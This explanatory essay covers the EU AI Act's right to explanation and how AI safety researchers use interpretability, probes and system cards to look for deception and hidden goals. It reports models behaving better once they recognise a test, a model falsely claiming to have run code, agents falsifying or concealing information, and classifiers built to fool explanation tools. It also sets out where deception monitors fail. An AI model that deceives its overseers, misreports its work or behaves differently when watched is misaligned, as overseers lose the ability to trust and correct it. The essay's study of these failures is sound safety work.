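Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used in hiring, education and credit assessment. If such a decision significantly affects a person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

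Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, because it also applies when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. The organisation that used the system owes the explanation, even if another company built it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already give the same right.

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed parts of the timetable shortly before then. As of December 2026, the main duties are:

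| Duty | Who owes it | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose deepfakes | Providers (who build systems) and deployers (who use them) | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Explain the AI system's role in a decision about a person (Article 86) | Deployers | 2 August 2026, on the wording of the Act |
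| Design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and people can oversee it | Providers | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The first two duties concern disclosure. Telling someone that they are talking to a chatbot does not explain any of its answers.

The 2026 amendments left Article 86's start date unchanged but postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Until a court rules on Article 86, someone refused a loan in the EU has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

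### Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation

The 2022 American circular came close to telling lenders to avoid models they cannot explain. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had argued more generally in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that are understandable in themselves.

Her first argument is that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model on every input, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time misleads people in the other 10% of cases, and they cannot tell which ones.

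She also argued that accuracy doesn't usually require a black box, at least for tables of meaningful data such as age, income or criminal record. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret, but three rules were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. They predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can apply these rules by hand and notice a wrong entry in the record.

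Rudin proposed that the law forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions if an understandable model performs equally well. Neither American credit law nor the GDPR goes this far.

Cynthia Rudin's evidence for readable models is strongest for tables of data and weaker for images and text. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples, and the comparison serves as the explanation. But in 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found that such a network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment. Readable models do not guarantee better decisions either. In experiments where people used a model to estimate apartment prices, those who could see all its weights were worse at correcting its mistake.

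A readable model helps the person affected only if its owner lets them read it. In both European cases the company withheld its method as a trade secret, and nothing in the rulings suggests that the company could not understand the score. So Rudin's proposal would also need a duty of disclosure.

### When the explainer and the person affected want different things

In 2022 Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck, Eric Raidl and Ulrike von Luxburg argued that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's purpose in situations they called adversarial. For example, a bank that has refused a customer may prefer an explanation that the customer will accept, whereas an engineer debugging a model wants the true one.

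The company chooses the model, the explanation method, the method's settings and the comparison data. These choices change the explanation, so the company can pick a convenient one, and there is no agreed correct explanation to check it against. Even for the simple scorecard above, a lender could lawfully give either of two sets of reasons, so it can pick the method that leaves out a factor it would rather not discuss. Complex models and newer methods offer far more choices.

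A developer can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that discriminated by race on real data but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explanations often pointed to a harmless feature.

Bordt and colleagues considered whether an auditor could stop a company from giving misleading explanations. The auditor would need access to the model to catch them, but with that access could test the model for discrimination directly, without the company's explanation. They concluded that lawmakers should decide what they want explanations to achieve, because there may often be better ways to achieve it.

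Their argument is convincing for feature attributions that a company produces for its critics. It applies less to counterfactuals, because an auditor can check whether one is true. Even so, a company can still choose the most convenient of several true counterfactuals. CK's case shows that the conflict of interest is real, even though no explanation algorithm was involved. The remedy there was a regulator or court with the power to see the actual calculation.

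### Understanding a decision well enough to contest it

According to the CJEU's press release on its Dun & Bradstreet ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. American credit law serves a similar purpose but requires less, since a lender may name a factor without explaining its effect.

One sentence about a higher income may meet this standard while revealing nothing about how the network works internally. A complete list of the weights or a perfectly traced circuit would fail because the applicant could not use it. The law also works one decision at a time and depends on someone noticing a harm and complaining. Safety researchers, however, need assurance about a whole model before its release, including how it would behave in situations that have not yet arisen.

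## How safety researchers use interpretability as evidence

A rejected loan applicant needs the reason for one decision, while a company about to release a language model has to judge how the model will act in millions of future conversations. Often the company wants to show that something is absent, such as hidden goals.

### What it takes to show that something is absent

If testers run 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and see no deception, then by a common statistical rule of thumb they can be 95% confident that the model deceives people in fewer than 3 in 4,000 conversations, or 0.075%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have almost 750 deceptive ones. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

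Newer models may do well on a safety test partly because they recognise it as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, peralice began the prompt by telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task.

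Safety researchers hope that a hidden goal would show up in a model's activations even while the model behaves well. Ruling out such a goal takes a far more complete explanation than a loan applicant needs of a lender's decision, because the lender can leave out minor factors without misleading anyone much. If a sparse autoencoder reconstructs 85% of the variance in a model's activations, the hidden goal could be in the other 15%. The method also has to work on new inputs, whereas the lender's explanation only has to be right about one applicant. A model may deceive people only in circumstances unlike any that the researchers have studied.

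The more likely a search is to find a hidden goal if a model has one, the stronger the evidence when it finds nothing. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and they use a tool that catches 60% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4%. If the tool catches only 10% of hidden goals, the chance falls only to about 9%. Researchers estimate this catch rate mainly through auditing games, in which some of them plant a goal in a model and others look for it.

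### Interpretability in system cards

A system card is a company's report on the abilities and risks of a new model, published with the model. In 2025 Anthropic began using interpretability in its system cards to check its own safety tests. For the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and reran the safety tests. Misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common in some of them. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported trying activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer.

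Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, sets out a more elaborate procedure:

1. Monitoring software flagged worrying transcripts, most of them from an early version of the model.
2. A natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into sentences, described the model's internal state at individual tokens.
3. An investigator program running on Claude looked for places where these descriptions differed from the model's written reasoning or went beyond its behaviour.
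4. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed the groups.

Anthropic lists ten patterns. In one case, the model rewrote a game's computer opponent and reported that the new version had won "in my runs", although it could not run code. At those words, the tool's descriptions included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In another case, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, but the tool described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. Anthropic concluded that the patterns matched those in earlier models and that none pointed to a significant misalignment concern.

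The procedure can add to what researchers know about behaviour they already suspect. It is much weaker evidence that nothing else is wrong, because it started from transcripts that the monitoring software had flagged. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the descriptions are right. Barez and colleagues warn that tools of this type can reconstruct the text the model was reading and infer an explanation from it, and they cite studies in which this was severe and common. In the coding case, the transcript alone shows that the model could not have run anything, so a tool that recovered the transcript could have produced the same description without detecting any awareness of lying. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tool that describes activations in sentences did not help them predict which edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

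Claude also investigated Claude. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum critique of an earlier card, objects that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

Anthropic wrote that a sufficiently clever model might fool the assessment. It raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of model behaviour seen in cybersecurity tests, not because of anything in the activations.

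For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used an AI judge to score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal descriptions linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems right, since testers need to know the effect's size and direction to correct for it. The suppression experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows one way to estimate the effect.

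A company's overall claim that misalignment is absent rests on more than interpretability. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in its models, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, the details of the training it actually used, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, so the conclusion of "very unlikely" depends on the four being fairly independent. If Anthropic's models could recognise tests in all of these settings, one error could weaken several grounds at once. Anthropic lists underestimated evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

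Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk from the newer model was still low, but described the company's risk assessments in general as gathering a lot of data, "and then we vibe".

### Probes as alarms

Safety researchers use probes to flag individual conversations that look deceptive or harmful, a narrower task than showing that a model has no hidden goals. Probes add little compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

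In early 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers in the test scenarios. The researchers still considered them too weak to be a robust defence.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell deceptive arguments about factual questions from honest ones. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes did no better than guessing. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion, and over 90% on versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. Boxo and colleagues also repeatedly removed the direction a probe relied on and trained a new one, much as in amnesic probing, and found from 20 to nearly 100 directions that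 carried the information, depending on the model. A researcher who suppresses a single "deception direction" and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the model has stopped representing deception.

Accuracy on a balanced test can make a probe look much more useful than it would be as a monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents that used tools under pressure. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, which means that it would score a random positive case above a random neutral one about 98% of the time. But its detection rate depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers accepted:

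| Target | False alarms on neutral turns | Deceptive transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2% | 56.8% |
| Falsification | 1% | 18.9% |
| Falsification, concealment or equivocation | 2% | 35.9% |

Suppose the agents take a million neutral turns and falsify something in 100 transcripts. At the 2% setting, reviewers would get 20,000 false alarms and about 57 real ones. The 1% setting would halve the false alarms but lose two-thirds of the real ones. A monitor like this could be a first filter for a more resource-intensive check, but a lack of alarms would not rule out falsification.

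The activations in this test came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts that Google's Gemini had produced. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the text as GLM-4.7-Flash represented it. That may be useful for monitoring, but it is not evidence about Gemini's internal state.

Probes that detect harmful requests are the closest to everyday use. In January 2026 Google DeepMind reported that probes lost accuracy when real inputs differed from their training data. Its researchers addressed this with new designs and more varied training data, and used the results in probes that now screen requests to Gemini. Combining probes with a language model that also checks requests gave the best results for the cost. A separate 2025 study found that counts of short word sequences detected malicious inputs about as well as probes did. A probe that does no better than word counts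 may have learned the wording of its training examples rather than what makes a request harmful.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well probes could detect harmful intent in prompts. They compared ordinary linear probes with probes limited to a few features of a sparse autoencoder. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt outside its training data. With about 20 features, the limited probe fitted its training data well but did noticeably worse on new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. These results led the team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

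The comparison favoured the probe in one respect, because the researchers already had labelled examples of what they were looking for, and sparse autoencoders are meant to work without such examples. The result is still strong evidence for starting with the probe, the simpler tool, when the danger is already known.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and his team described a wider change in approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability. They would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead choose a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a stand-in task with a checkable answer, and try the simplest method first, even if that meant only prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. One of their examples was Anthropic's suppression of evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, which applied a simple method to a question that mattered for a release.

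The pragmatic approach sets a lower standard for explanations. A probe that catches harmful requests is useful even if nobody knows why it works, just as the program in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment helped users by highlighting punctuation. But a method that succeeds on a stand-in task may not work on a danger that the task does not resemble.

### The dispute over assurance

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Two sceptical replies appeared the next month.

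Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that the search for mechanisms was misguided. They said that years of work on saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, and pictures of what neurons respond to had delivered less than supporters hoped. A model that takes up a terabyte, they suggested, may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott thought AI researchers should study patterns spread over many neurons, just as scientists predict the weather without following single molecules. They objected to starting from the smallest parts of a model, but not to looking inside it.

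Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism. Biologists study mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and none of these levels is the only real one. Similarly, a network need not have one true division into parts, and the best division depends on whether a researcher wants to control outputs or detect deception. This answers the complaint about small parts, but not the complaint about results. It also doesn't solve the problem of size. A higher-level account is short only if it leaves things out, and a researcher who wants to rule out a hidden goal has to worry about what is missing.

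Nanda argued that interpretability would not reliably find deception in advanced AI, because its tools make errors of unknown size and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. But he thought behavioural tests had serious limits too, so he wanted interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of protection.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written in August for a meeting of interpretability researchers, is the most candid defence because Potts concedes the point about safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, traced the causes without any formal interpretability method, and fixed it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit or mechanistic analysis. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk,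 he would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave.

He would still invest in interpretability for the long term, to support those tests and to prepare for when they stop working, which he expects to happen as AI takes on more important tasks and situations become more adversarial. Potts rejects the claim that networks are too complex to understand. He argues that they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. This is a good reason to think that progress is possible, but it does not show that researchers will understand networks before behavioural tests fail.

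Leo Gao, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim in December 2025, in reply to the pragmatic turn. He argued that someone who understands a mechanism can fix the cause of a fault, while someone who sees only behaviour may fix just the cases they happened to test. He pointed to the much smaller and cleaner circuits in language models that his team had trained with most of their weights at zero. But those models are small and were built to be readable, so they are weak evidence about the models that companies release.

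None of these writers thinks that current tools can certify a model as safe. They disagree about what to do, and the answer depends largely on how quickly behavioural tests will lose their value. The approach in Anthropic's September 2026 card is close to what Potts recommended, using behavioural monitoring to find suspicious transcripts and interpretability to examine them. But the card doesn't provide the example he lacked, of an interpretability tool finding a serious problem that behavioural tests had missed.

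### Five dimensions for judging an explanation

Barez and colleagues think that part of the difficulty is that researchers test their methods in incompatible ways. They proposed in November 2026 to judge every explanation of a model's behaviour on five dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers check | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a component's importance score matches the effect of changing it | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
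| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for | Share of inputs on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that should not matter | Agreement between features found with different random seeds |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Performance after switching off the components, or everything else |
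| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | Gain in people's accuracy at predicting the model's output |

Completeness here is different from the axiom of that name for feature attribution, which requires the attributions to add up to the change in output. The measures of necessity and sufficiency are simple ratios:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the components switched off / normal performance)

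sufficiency = performance with only these components active / normal performance

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 scores about 0.87 on sufficiency, but its name-mover heads score only about 0.05 on necessity because backup heads compensate when the name-movers are removed. Reporting only one number would mislead readers about how the model works.

Researchers would also compare each method with random directions, single neurons and ordinary probes, and report its failures. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary and that testing on all five dimensions, especially with people, is expensive. The measures are also limited as evidence of safety because almost all of them are averages over prompts that show a chosen behaviour. A high score means that researchers have explained that behaviour well, but the model could still have another behaviour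 that they did not think to study.

### How the standards compare

| Standard | Explainable AI, saliency maps and BERTology | Safety-motivated interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tests | Common in later work on attention and probes, often after critics had shown the need | Usual for circuits, less so for probes and descriptions in sentences |
| Planted flaws | Mostly visible cues, such as watermarks and hospital tags | Goals that a model has learned to conceal |
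| Baselines | Untrained networks and control tasks since 2018–19 | Random baselines for sparse autoencoders mostly since 2025 |
| Peer review | Conferences and journals | Many blog posts and company reports, with more conference papers since 2023 |
| Tests with people | Rare, but with an established literature | Very rare, and often with AI agents in place of people |

Safety researchers have a better record than earlier interpretability researchers on causal tests and hidden goals. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that mechanistic researchers test claims about attention by intervention more often than NLP researchers did, though they add that many early NLP studies of single neurons also used interventions. Auditing games use models trained to conceal their flaws, which most tests of saliency maps did not, so the games are closer to the danger that worries safety researchers. Earlier work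 did include some cases of concealment, such as the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to mislead LIME and SHAP.

The critics have a strong case on baselines. Barez and colleagues report that researchers often leave out comparisons with behavioural methods and random activations, show carefully chosen examples, and do more to show that an explanation is understandable than that it is faithful. Critics found the same faults in saliency maps and probes years earlier. However, saliency maps had been in use for about five years before Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation tests, while sparse autoencoders faced similar tests after about two.

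The arguments for and against peer review are more evenly balanced. Some safety researchers argued against publishing at all, because their findings might help others build more dangerous systems. Companies also have a practical reason not to wait for review, since an analysis that arrives months after a model's release cannot inform the decision to release it. But outsiders usually cannot rerun an analysis of a private model's activations, so readers of a system card have to trust the company in a way that readers of a paper on BERT did not. Forum critics such as cheema provide some outside review, but they can check only what the company publishes.

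Many NLP researchers also think the newcomers could have avoided some mistakes by reading earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote one who joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". They point out that a popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had used it on neural networks in 2020. Old arguments about whether correlations are enough and how powerful a probe should be also came back.

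Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the mechanistic community with bringing new popularity, energy and money to interpretability. They warned in 2024 that safety researchers might lose faith in mechanistic interpretability and leave. Google DeepMind's interpretability team stayed in the field, but within a year it had turned from sparse autoencoders towards simpler tools, including the linear probe, which NLP researchers had been using since about 2016.
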